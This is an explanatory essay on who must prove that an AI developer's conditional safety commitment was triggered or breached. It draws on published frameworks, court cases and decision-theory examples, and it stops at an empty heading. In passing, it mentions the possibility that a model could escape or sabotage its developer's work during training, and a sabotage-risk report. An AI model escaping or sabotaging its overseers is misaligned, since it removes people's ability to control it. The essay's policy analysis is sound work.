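# Who must prove that a conditional AI safety commitment was triggered or breached

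## What a conditional safety commitment is and what can be disputed about it

A conditional safety commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to take a safety measure, or to stop work, if a stated condition is met. Writers on AI policy also call it an if-then commitment. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each published a safety framework, a document that contains such promises. The condition is usually that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. People can disagree about whether the model has that ability and whether the developer then kept its promise. Courts, auditors and arms inspectors have long had rules for settling factual disputes, but a voluntary promise by an AI developer has no such rules unless someone writes them in.

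### The parts of a commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gave a simple example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get such help from it. As a rule about release, the promise is that if a model can do X, the developer must put safeguard Y in place before releasing it. A promise like this has up to five parts.

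The trigger is the condition that brings the duty into force, in this case the model's ability. Karnofsky also wrote a fuller version, which shows how much a drafter has to settle. The attacker he describes probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. To meet the trigger, the model's advice must give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He still left open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

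A drafter can also tie the trigger to a test result, as Anthropic (2023) did in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic designed its tests to give a positive result at a level of ability slightly below the one it was worried about, and promised to repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods). Anyone who later has to prove that the trigger was met can then cite a recorded score instead of inferring the model's ability from many scores.

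The duty is what the developer must then do. In Karnofsky's version, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and it must store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Other duties, such as Anthropic's promise to test every three months, apply whatever the model can do. Google DeepMind's first framework had triggers without matching safeguards, and Karnofsky noted that the company would choose the safeguards case by case. An outsider who proved that a model had met one of those triggers would still have had no particular safeguard to ask for.

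An exception clause releases the developer from the duty in stated circumstances. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and would make its case publicly as far as it could. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, suggested a wider clause in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under that clause, a developer might in some scenarios continue if it believed that other developers' work already posed an unacceptable risk and if it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

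The decider is the person or body whose finding counts. A commitment is self-judging if the party bound by it is also the decider, as Anthropic was under its first policy. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure the company kept its commitments. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body of the company. Anthropic did not name anyone to decide that a test alarm had been too cautious, although the board had to approve the new tests that would follow such a finding.

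The remedy is what follows a breach. A developer breaches a commitment if it fails to do what the commitment requires once the trigger has occurred, or if it neglects a procedure that the commitment always requires. In the 2023 policy the remedies were internal, and none depended on a request from outside. The Responsible Scaling Officer would report shortcomings to the board each quarter. If a model overshot a threshold during training, staff would lock down access to its weights, senior executives would consider deleting them, and the company would write a post-mortem.

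### Three disputes about one promise

Critics and developers can argue over whether the trigger occurred, whether the developer performed its duty, and whether an exception applied. A side that wins one of these arguments may still lose another.

Suppose that a developer has made the simple promise above, and has also promised to test every three months. It releases a model, and critics accuse it of a breach. The developer responds with a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. If the trial is sound, the trigger was not met and safeguard Y was never due. But if five months had passed since the previous test, the developer has still broken its promise to test every three months, even if the model is harmless.

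A developer can also lose on the trigger but win on the duty. The critics may prove that the model has the dangerous ability, while the developer proves that experts spent weeks trying to get the advice out of the released version and failed. A developer that loses on both may still invoke its exception clause. The dispute is then about a rival's models, which neither side may know much about.

Anthropic gave an example of the first pattern in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It reported that it had completed its latest tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was still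 planning the safeguards for its next level of danger. So by its own account, it had failed to follow its procedures but had not reached a trigger. The new version of the policy lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

A test that fails to draw out a model's best performance falls short of the testing duty. It also undermines the finding that the model was below the threshold, and so that the commitment was not triggered. Anthropic thought its tests were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model, but it was judging its own tests and cited no outside check.

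### Burdens, standards and defaults

Lawyers have separate terms for the separate ways in which an argument about facts can be lost.

The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decider to consider a question. A critic who claims that a model can help build a weapon but offers only a hunch has not met this burden. Courts need such a rule because they do not look for facts themselves. According to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a court waits for the parties to bring evidence, and the side with the burden loses if nobody brings any.

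The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence does not settle the question. If test results are evenly balanced on whether a model is dangerous and the developer carries this burden, the decider must treat the model as dangerous. The US Department of Labor once applied a "true doubt" rule to certain workers' benefit claims, under which the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Greenwich Collieries* (1994), in an opinion by Justice O'Connor. The phrase "burden of proof" causes confusion because it can mean either the burden of persuasion or the burden of production.

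The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. If a decider thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, they will find that it does under a "more likely than not" standard, but probably not under a "clear and convincing" one. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides and reflects how much the decision matters. In an ordinary dispute over money, the standard is "more likely than not", and the sides share that risk roughly equally. In a criminal trial, society takes on almost all of the risk by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing" standard lies between these two, and courts use it in cases such as fraud and deportation.

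The default is what people treat as true, and what the developer may do, while the question is open. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a test alarm went off before the next level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training while it analysed the risk. With the opposite default, Anthropic would have used the same test and threshold but kept training during the analysis. The default is separate from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses at the end of the inquiry. When a new model may be out of date within months, the default could easily matter more than the final answer.

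A text can leave these matters open, as statutes sometimes do. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law on the schooling of disabled children that provided for hearings, witnesses and appeals but did not state which side bore the burden of proof.

### Why AI makes the question hard

The developer has most of the evidence, since it has the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests. Outsiders know about the late and weak tests of 2024 because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Publication helps only if somebody checks what is published, and METR's policy director, Painter (2025), worried in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that hardly anyone would. He also thought that companies' reports easily slip into describing an exploration of a model's abilities, when readers need an argument that the tests establish an upper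 limit on those abilities.

The tests are indirect. A direct test would give novices some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who have no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology or laboratory exercises with a harmless substitute. If a model fails an easy task, that is decent evidence that it would fail the hard one, but little can be concluded if it passes. Karnofsky pointed to errors in both directions. A model that looks incapable may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools, and a model that looks capable may only have memorised similar problems. He concluded that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely.

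That affects the standard of proof, since a developer that had to prove inability beyond all doubt would always lose. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Addington*, where Texas wanted to confine a man indefinitely to a mental hospital because he was ill and probably dangerous. The Court required "clear and convincing" evidence rather than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet the higher standard. The parallel is imperfect, since *Addington* concerned a man's liberty rather than a company's product, but in both cases the decider has to predict danger from expert opinion.

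Better models have made the difficulty worse. Painter observed in February 2025 that the argument for current models being safe was that they could not yet do serious harm, and that testers were finding it harder to devise tasks that models would fail. A year later Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

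Finally, harm may occur before anyone can prove the danger. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted in a discussion of calls for "evidence-based" regulation that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will have happened. Tying the trigger to a model's abilities rather than to an injury lets a developer act in time, but it relies on forecasts, some of which will be wrong. A false alarm delays a useful product, while a missed danger could lead to a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined in 2023 as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

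### From voluntary frameworks to laws

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy and credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. A week later, that team published its own general account, which said that a good policy covers limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability includes giving outsiders a way to verify that the developer is keeping its commitments. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

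Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (21 May 2024) announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. By February 2025, Painter counted up to 20 signatories. The pledge was largely self-judging, since in the passage that Karnofsky reproduced, the companies would go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough.

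Karnofsky's paper, published later in 2024, is the fullest general defence of the idea. He argued that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who think they will never arrive can accept the same promise, because it requires little beyond testing until the trigger occurs. He did not think promises alone would hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He expected a year or two of voluntary experiment, then formal standards and outside audits, and then regulation based on whatever had proved practical, perhaps as soon as about two years after he wrote.

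Transformer described three views on regulation. Some people wanted the commitments to stay voluntary, some wanted governments to make companies write and keep their own commitments, and some wanted governments to write the commitments. SB 1047, a Californian bill that did not become law, took the second approach. Transformer's writer also favoured it, arguing that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces, and that too little is known about dangerous abilities to fix the details in a statute. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that refer to developers' own frameworks in different ways.

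Once a law holds a developer to its own framework, a vague trigger or a generous exception clause in that framework can decide a case. The date can also decide it, because a critic has to establish which version was in force, and Anthropic alone had issued eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026.

Whether a commitment is voluntary or backed by statute, a dispute about it raises four questions. The first is whether the critic must show that the model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is not. The second is how convincing the evidence must be. The third is who judges the evidence: the developer's own board, an outside reviewer or a court. The fourth is whether the developer may go on training and selling the model until the dispute is resolved.

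## How to decide who should carry the burden of proof

Lawyers and economists usually give four reasons for putting the burden of proof on one side of a dispute: that side is making the claim, it can get the evidence more easily, a mistake in its favour would do more harm than one against it, and its version of the facts is less likely. These reasons can conflict in disputes over whether an AI model is dangerous, because the critic usually makes the claim while the developer has the evidence.

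### The usual grounds

Courts normally require whoever asks for something to prove the facts that would justify the request. The U.S. Supreme Court followed this rule in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute over a disabled child's schooling, and put the burden on the parents because they were the ones seeking relief. The parents had objected that the school knew far more than they did. Justice O'Connor answered that Congress had already addressed that problem by letting parents see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation of their child. Justice Ginsburg dissented and would have put the burden on the school. An outsider who doubts an AI company's claims has no such rights unless a law or the company grants them, so O'Connor's reason for leaving the burden on the claimant is weaker in that setting.

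The rule's result also depends heavily on how the commitment is worded, even when the facts in dispute are the same. If a developer promises safeguards for any model that can help build a weapon, the critic has to claim that this model can. But if the developer promises to release only models it has shown to be harmless, the developer has to claim that this one is harmless. The rule therefore helps in reading a finished commitment but gives almost no help to someone still drafting one.

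Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier combined cost and likelihood in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, using a simple model of a lawsuit over whether some event X happened. Both sides know what the evidence shows. If the plaintiff has the burden, she presents the evidence when it shows that X happened and otherwise saves her money. The defendant never presents anything, because he wins anyway if X did not happen and the evidence can only hurt him if it did. If the defendant has the burden, the roles are reversed. Only one side ever pays for evidence, and it pays only when the evidence is on its side. A court that wants to keep costs down should therefore put the burden on the plaintiff if

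(probability that X happened) × (plaintiff's cost of showing that it did) < (probability that X did not happen) × (defendant's cost of showing that it did not).

Suppose a patient claims that a surgeon was careless. If the court knows only that a difficult operation failed, carelessness is still fairly unlikely, which favours giving the patient the burden of proof. If the surgeon left an instrument inside the patient, carelessness is likely, and the surgeon should probably have to explain.

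Suppose X is a model's ability to help build a weapon, and there is a 20 percent chance that the model has it. Under this test, the critic should carry the burden unless proving the ability would cost the critic more than four times what disproving it would cost the developer. If the chance is only 1 percent, the critic's cost would have to be more than 99 times as high. So there is a good case for not putting the burden on developers of weak models, but it weakens as models improve. Critics who lack the test records and can only use the public version of the model can easily face costs four times the developer's. A right to demand the records would help, but Hay and Spier point out that searching costs money too. An outsider who can't tell which files matter, and has no reason to trust the developer about which are useless, may have to read them all.

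Their model leaves out the harm from wrong decisions because it assumes that the evidence will settle the question once somebody presents it. Evidence about dangerous capabilities often does not, so it matters which mistake is worse.

The legal economist Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, found surprisingly little reasoning behind the usual standards. He suspected that courts use the 50 percent line in civil cases mainly because it is an obvious place to draw one. He compared the choice to deciding whether to operate on a patient. A sensible doctor would consider how likely the patient is to be ill, but also how much surgery helps people who need it and harms those who don't. Kaplow added that high stakes do not by themselves justify demanding more proof, because if both kinds of mistake become ten times as harmful, the balance between them stays the same.

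A burden of proof also affects how people behave before any dispute begins. If developers expect critics to fail to prove their case, they have less reason to be careful, and if they fear wrongful findings, they may abandon useful work. Kaplow therefore thought the medical comparison was close for rules about future conduct but much less close for rules that penalise past conduct. Deciding whether a trigger has occurred is mostly about future conduct, because it determines which safeguards the developer must now apply, while deciding whether the developer committed a breach is about past conduct.

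*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) finds that when a dispute concerns one party's own conduct, it affects that party's incentives most if the other party has the burden of proof. A breach is the developer's conduct, whereas a trigger depends on what the model can do, although how hard the developer looked for that capability is also conduct. Putting the burden on developers for triggers therefore doesn't mean they should also bear it for breaches.

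### Conditions and exceptions in contracts

Merger disputes show how contract law assigns the burden of proof when a promise is conditional. A buyer can usually refuse to complete a purchase if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect" (roughly, a severe and lasting decline) before closing. In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), the buyer argued that the seller had to prove no such effect had occurred, since this was a condition of closing. The Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the court put the burden on the party seeking to excuse its own performance, absent clear contract language to the contrary.

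The burden of proof can decide a case. In a 2001 dispute over the beef producer IBP, the judge called the question close after IBP's quarterly earnings had fallen by 64 percent. The buyer, which had offered no expert evidence that the damage would last, lost the case.

*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) was more complicated because the contract had exceptions, and exclusions from those exceptions. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, had agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs. Akorn's revenue then fell 25 percent in 2017 and its operating profit became a loss, so Fresenius backed out. Akorn blamed trouble across the industry. The contract made an exception for industry-wide effects, but not for those that hit Akorn disproportionately.

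The judge rejected Akorn's argument. He found that its problems came mainly from new competitors for its three top products and from the loss of a key contract, and that it had in any case done much worse than its peers. He assumed for the purposes of the decision that Fresenius had to prove everything. In a footnote, however, he described a division of the burden that he thought preferable:

- Fresenius would have to prove the material decline.
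- Akorn would then have to prove that the cause fell within an exception.
- If Akorn succeeded, Fresenius would have to prove that Akorn had suffered disproportionately.

Each party would thus have to prove that the contract terms that help it apply. Insurance law is similar. Policyholders must prove that the policy covers their kind of loss, and insurers must prove that an exclusion applies. In a 2021 merger case, another judge of the same court ruled against a buyer that had failed to prove disproportionate harm.

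If a decider treated a safety commitment like a contract, the critic would have to prove that the model had reached the trigger. A developer that wanted to rely on an exception clause, for example because a rival was behaving recklessly, would have to prove that the exception applied. These are only defaults, because clear language overrides the *Hexion* rule. For example, a developer could promise to treat the trigger as met unless its tests rule out the capability, and the developer would then carry the burden of proof.

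Under the Akorn contract, a fall in the share price or a missed forecast did not count as a material adverse effect, but whatever caused it could. Drafters of a safety commitment can similarly choose whether a bad test result is the trigger itself or only evidence of it.

The analogy is imperfect because the public, unlike Fresenius, has not bargained for rights with AI developers. Fresenius's expert could also analyse Akorn's accounts in front of the judge, whereas critics of AI developers usually cannot show anyone the equivalent records.

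### When to treat a trigger as met

The doctor's reasoning can be made exact. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. Let F be the cost of acting needlessly, such as delay and lost usefulness, and M the cost of failing to act when the capability is real. If the developer applies the safeguards, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × F. If it does not, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

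p > F / (F + M).

The court's "more likely than not" standard is the special case in which F and M are equal. Only the ratio of F to M matters, as Kaplow's point about high stakes implies.

An example shows how demanding this can be. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose missing a capability does 19 times as much harm as applying needless safeguards. The action threshold is then a 5 percent chance that the model has the capability. Suppose also that the chance before testing is 20 percent, and that the developer's test detects the capability 70 percent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent.

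Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the capability, and the test would catch 140 of them and miss 60. Of the 800 models without the capability, 80 would set off a false alarm and 720 would pass. So 780 models would pass, and 60 of those, or 7.7 percent, would have the capability. Passing is evidence of safety, since it lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 20 percent to 7.7 percent. But that is still above the 5 percent threshold, so the developer should treat the trigger as met even though the model passed.

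A weaker test leaves more doubt. If it detects the capability only 40 percent of the time, 120 of the 840 models that pass (14.3 percent) are dangerous. To bring that share below 5 percent with the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to detect the capability about 81 percent of the time.

The developer could also run a second test. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, two clean results would lower the probability to 2.7 percent. But testers who fail to draw out a model's best performance will probably fail in the same way twice, so the second result would add little. If the starting probability had been 13 percent instead of 20, a single pass on the original test would have been just enough. Two honest people who agree on how accurate the test is can therefore still disagree about whether the trigger was met, because they started from different estimates.

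F also depends on what the commitment requires. If F is 9 for a needless full pause and M is still 19, the threshold for a pause is 32 percent. After the clean result, the developer in the example should apply the safeguards but need not pause. A commitment that ties every duty to a single trigger would require both or neither.

A 5 percent threshold in effect places a heavy burden of persuasion on the developer, which must make people more than 95 percent confident that the capability is absent. A developer bears much of the loss from delay but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so if it chooses the threshold by weighing only its own losses, it will set it too high.

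In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered the related question of how much risk from a model is acceptable. They judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable for decisions to rest solely on a numerical limit like the one in American aviation rules, which is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. They also warned that numerical limits could tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They advised companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds. They considered regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

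The formula is open to the same doubts. It is probably more useful to a drafter setting how sensitive the tests must be than to a decider trying to calculate the exact probability for one model. Even with rough numbers, it shows that a clean result from a mediocre test may not be enough.

### What silence can prove

A decider can sometimes learn from a developer's silence. Suppose outsiders know that every developer has run the same danger test. Scores are evenly spread from 0 for harmless to 100 for very dangerous. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but cannot publish a false one. If outsiders assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer below 50 does better by publishing. Those that stay silent then average about 75. Once outsiders realise this, developers with scores between 50 and 75 will publish too, and so on until only those with the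 very worst scores have any reason to stay silent.

If people read silence as bad news, the informed party will reveal its evidence without being forced to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the product.

In Hay and Spier's courtroom example, both sides have a videotape that shows whether the defendant was negligent, and everyone expects the plaintiff to win if neither side plays it. If neither does, the court can conclude that the defendant was negligent, because he would have played a tape that cleared him. This holds whether the standard of proof is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the duty to produce evidence is separate from how convincing the evidence must be.

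The opposite expectation would work equally well in their example. If everyone expects the defendant to win when nobody plays the tape, the plaintiff will play it whenever it helps her, so her silence is evidence that he was careful. A rule about the burden of proof settles which way people should interpret silence. But this symmetry depends on both sides having the tape. In a dispute about an AI model, the critic usually doesn't have the equivalent evidence, so the critic's failure to produce it is only weak evidence that the model is safe, while the developer's failure can be strong evidence that it isn't. That is a strong reason to put at least the burden of production on the developer.

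However, the inference from a developer's silence fails in several common situations. One is that outsiders may not know whether the evidence exists. A developer that never ran the test looks the same as one that is hiding a bad result, and if people give silent developers the benefit of the doubt, developers have an incentive not to test. Under a duty to test on a schedule, such as the three-month rule in Anthropic's first policy, a developer can't excuse its silence by saying it never ran the test.

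The argument also depends on disclosures that people can check. A developer might run a test five times and publish only the most reassuring result. Hay and Spier avoid this problem by assuming that the court sees either all the evidence or none of it. They reason that an opponent would supply whatever one party left out, but a developer's critics cannot supply records they have never seen.

A developer may have good reason not to publish even favorable test results. A detailed account of how testers tried to get a model's help with a pathogen could help an attacker, and test methods may be trade secrets. Silence is weaker evidence against the developer when it has such a reason, although the reason is less persuasive if the developer could have shown the results privately to a trusted reviewer.

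Finally, somebody has to notice and care when a developer stays silent. If Painter is right that hardly anyone will check what developers publish, developers are under little pressure to publish more.

### The argument that developers should prove safety

Soon after Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, a critic in an online discussion complained that such policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because companies could keep building larger models until somebody showed that the danger was clear and imminent. The critic feared that governments would copy this arrangement and let a company continue until auditors had found clear signs of danger and proved its safeguards inadequate. The critic wanted developers to offer positive evidence of safety instead, as companies do in other high-risk industries.

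There are certainly precedents. American drug makers must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The argument for treating AI developers in the same way has roughly five premises:

1. Missing a dangerous capability would cost much more than applying safeguards needlessly.
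2. Before testing, the chance that a leading model has such a capability is too high to ignore.
3. The developer can produce the relevant evidence much more cheaply than anyone else.
4. The developer chooses to create the risk and profits from it, while other people would suffer most of the harm.
5. The developer of a safe model can usually produce enough evidence to show that it is safe.

If all five are true, developers should have to show that a model is safe before they take the step that could cause harm.

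The premise about costs is convincing when the possible harm is thousands of deaths and the duty is to add a filter or improve security, but less convincing when the duty is to stop work for a year. The premise about likelihood was doubtful for most models in 2023. It has become more plausible as models have improved, but it is still false for many small ones.

The claim that developers can get the evidence more easily is the hardest of the five to dispute. It is a reason to give developers the burden of production, which means making them run tests and show the results, but it doesn't settle how to decide a case when the results are inconclusive. Someone who accepts the claim but thinks the two kinds of mistake are equally bad should want developers to disclose their tests and should settle close cases by asking what is more likely than not.

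The premise about who creates the risk is partly moral, because people generally think that someone who imposes a danger on strangers owes them a justification. It is also one-sided, because strangers benefit from useful models too. Most of the objections concern the premise that safe developers can prove that they are safe.

On the numbers in the example above, the early complaint about Anthropic's policy was fair. The policy made the company responsible for testing, so outsiders did not have to produce the first evidence. But it required stricter safeguards only after a positive result, so the company could proceed if a model passed and some doubt remained. In the example, a developer that proceeded after a clean result would face an expected loss of about 1.5 units from a missed capability, compared with about 0.9 units from adding safeguards that might be needless.

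Anthropic partly addressed this by designing its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that worried it. Suppose such a margin raises the detection rate from 70 to 90 percent and the false alarm rate from 10 to 30 percent. A clean result then leaves a 3.4 percent chance that the model has the capability, which is below the threshold. A drafter can therefore shift the burden of persuasion towards the developer without mentioning it, by making the tests more sensitive, though in this example the developer would face three times as many false alarms.

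### Objections to that argument

The common objection that nobody can prove a negative is decisive only if the standard is certainty. The action threshold in the example requires 95 percent confidence, which a good enough test can provide. Developers can instead concede that the model may have the capability and show that their safeguards would stop people from using it.

A decider can also require the critic to be specific. Once the developer has presented a reasonable body of tests, a critic who wants to reopen the question should have to name a method the testers missed or a flaw in what they did. This would put a modest burden of production on the critic and leave the burden of persuasion with the developer. The reply is still incomplete because it depends on knowing the test's detection rate, and testers rarely have a set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure it.

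In the same online discussion, one participant thought that putting the burden on developers was safer and probably appropriate, but worried that the requirement could be circular. Developers might have to build a larger model to get evidence that it is safe, but they would not be allowed to build it until they had that evidence. Splitting the decision into steps partly solves this. A developer could be allowed to train a model under tight security after making a fairly limited case for its safety, then have to make a stronger case before releasing it. This doesn't help if training itself is the dangerous step, for example because the model could escape or sabotage its developer's work during training.

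The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more general objection to putting the burden of proof on whoever introduces a risk, as strong forms of the precautionary principle do. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that a strong principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. For example, keeping a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe may kill patients it would have saved. He thought people find the principle workable only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

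Withholding an AI model could delay medical research, deprive defenders of a tool for finding security flaws before attackers do, or leave the market to a less careful developer. Anyone who would require a developer to prove that releasing a model carries no risk should have to explain why withholding it requires no such proof.

The objection is much weaker against a rule that counts both kinds of mistake. F includes the benefits that people lose through needless safeguards. If those benefits are large, say 10 units instead of 1, the threshold in the example rises from 5 percent to 34 percent, and the 7.7 percent left by the clean test falls below it. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the downsides of the precautions. Conditional commitments can fit that description fairly well,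 since they apply only to severe dangers and often require safeguards instead of a ban. When both releasing and withholding a model might lead to disaster, the formula is still correct but hard to apply, because nobody has good numbers to put into it.

A heavy burden may also favour large companies. If an adequate safety case costs $5 million, it would take up 0.5% of a $1 billion training budget but 50% of a $10 million one. Large developers could easily afford it and might even welcome it, especially if they had helped write the standard. Smaller ones might give up, an example of the chilling effect Kaplow describes.

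The usual reply is to exempt models that are unlikely to be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues recommend using the computing power used in training as a first filter because it is easy to measure early, and the European Union uses such a figure to identify models that need closer attention. Hay and Spier's comparison of costs also supports an exemption, since a low chance of danger and a high cost of disproving it are both reasons to leave the burden on the critic. Governments could also pay for shared tests so that small developers would not each have to invent their own.

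Computing power is a very imperfect guide to risk, however, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. A small developer could cheaply modify a powerful model that someone else trained, and the result might be as dangerous as anything a large company makes. An exemption should therefore end once there is credible evidence of a dangerous capability, whatever the developer's size.

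## Proving that a dangerous capability has been reached

AI developers have used three rules for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold:

- Crossed unless ruled out: the developer must treat the threshold as crossed if it cannot show that the model falls short of it.
- Crossed only if shown: the threshold counts as crossed once somebody has positive evidence that the model has the ability.
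- Crossed when the company so determines: the developer decides, and its framework does not fix which way an unsettled question should go.

Suppose testers have worked hard on a model and still can't tell whether it could help a novice build a weapon. A developer that must rule the ability out has to add safeguards, while one that waits for positive evidence of it does not. If the developer decides for itself how to treat such a result, outsiders can't know in advance what it will do.

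### The wording of the frameworks

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic had to rule out dangerous capabilities in its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even after the ordinary improvements that outsiders can make to a finished model. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the next level of safeguards.

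To show that a model lacked a dangerous capability, Anthropic had to do four things. It had to work out how the most likely attacks would go and make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any that carried substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed for these attacks. It had to try to draw out those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without safety training. It also had to forecast informally how much the model's results would improve before the next round of tests.

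Anthropic carried the burden of persuasion, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether it had met that burden. Anthropic warned in a footnote that it might for a long period be unable either to show that a model was close to a threshold or to rule out the risk "to our satisfaction".

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 requires positive evidence of danger. A model reaches the critical level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" makes this much harder to prove, because a critic must also show that an attacker couldn't get the same help elsewhere. A critic could demonstrate that a model gives excellent instructions for making a toxin and still fail, because the same help is available from textbooks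 or perhaps from another company's model.

Google DeepMind also looks for positive evidence that a model has reached what it calls a critical capability level, but it adds a safety margin. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in September 2025, describes early-warning tests with an "alert threshold" set to flag models that may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one level of cyber ability but not the level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. An alert lets a company prepare without first settling whether the model is dangerous, but it doesn't help much if the company and its critics disagree about what happened after the alert.

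OpenAI leaves more to judgment. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), good scores on certain tests only indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can find that the threshold "has been crossed", and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The framework does not specify what these decision-makers must do if they remain unsure.

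Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, the threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation. A critic can argue that Anthropic should have determined this, but can hardly prove that the threshold was met before Anthropic does so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these policies closely, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 rests on trust, because it relies on flexible arguments and the company can change its contents at any time.

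The new wording contains some standards of proof, which differ between clauses. To find a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress. It need only find it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, but must find it likely that the trend will lead to still greater acceleration. An expectation is easier to establish than an observation, so in that respect the threshold is easier to meet than one that requires observed results.

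Anthropic gave up the older rule because its tests gave unclear results. It found that models came close to its thresholds without any clear sign of whether they had crossed them, and that biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). This uncertainty made the thresholds a poor way to persuade governments or competitors to act. It is a weaker reason to stop using them inside the company, because a rule that treats a threshold as crossed when in doubt is designed for unclear results.

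### Four decisions made in doubt

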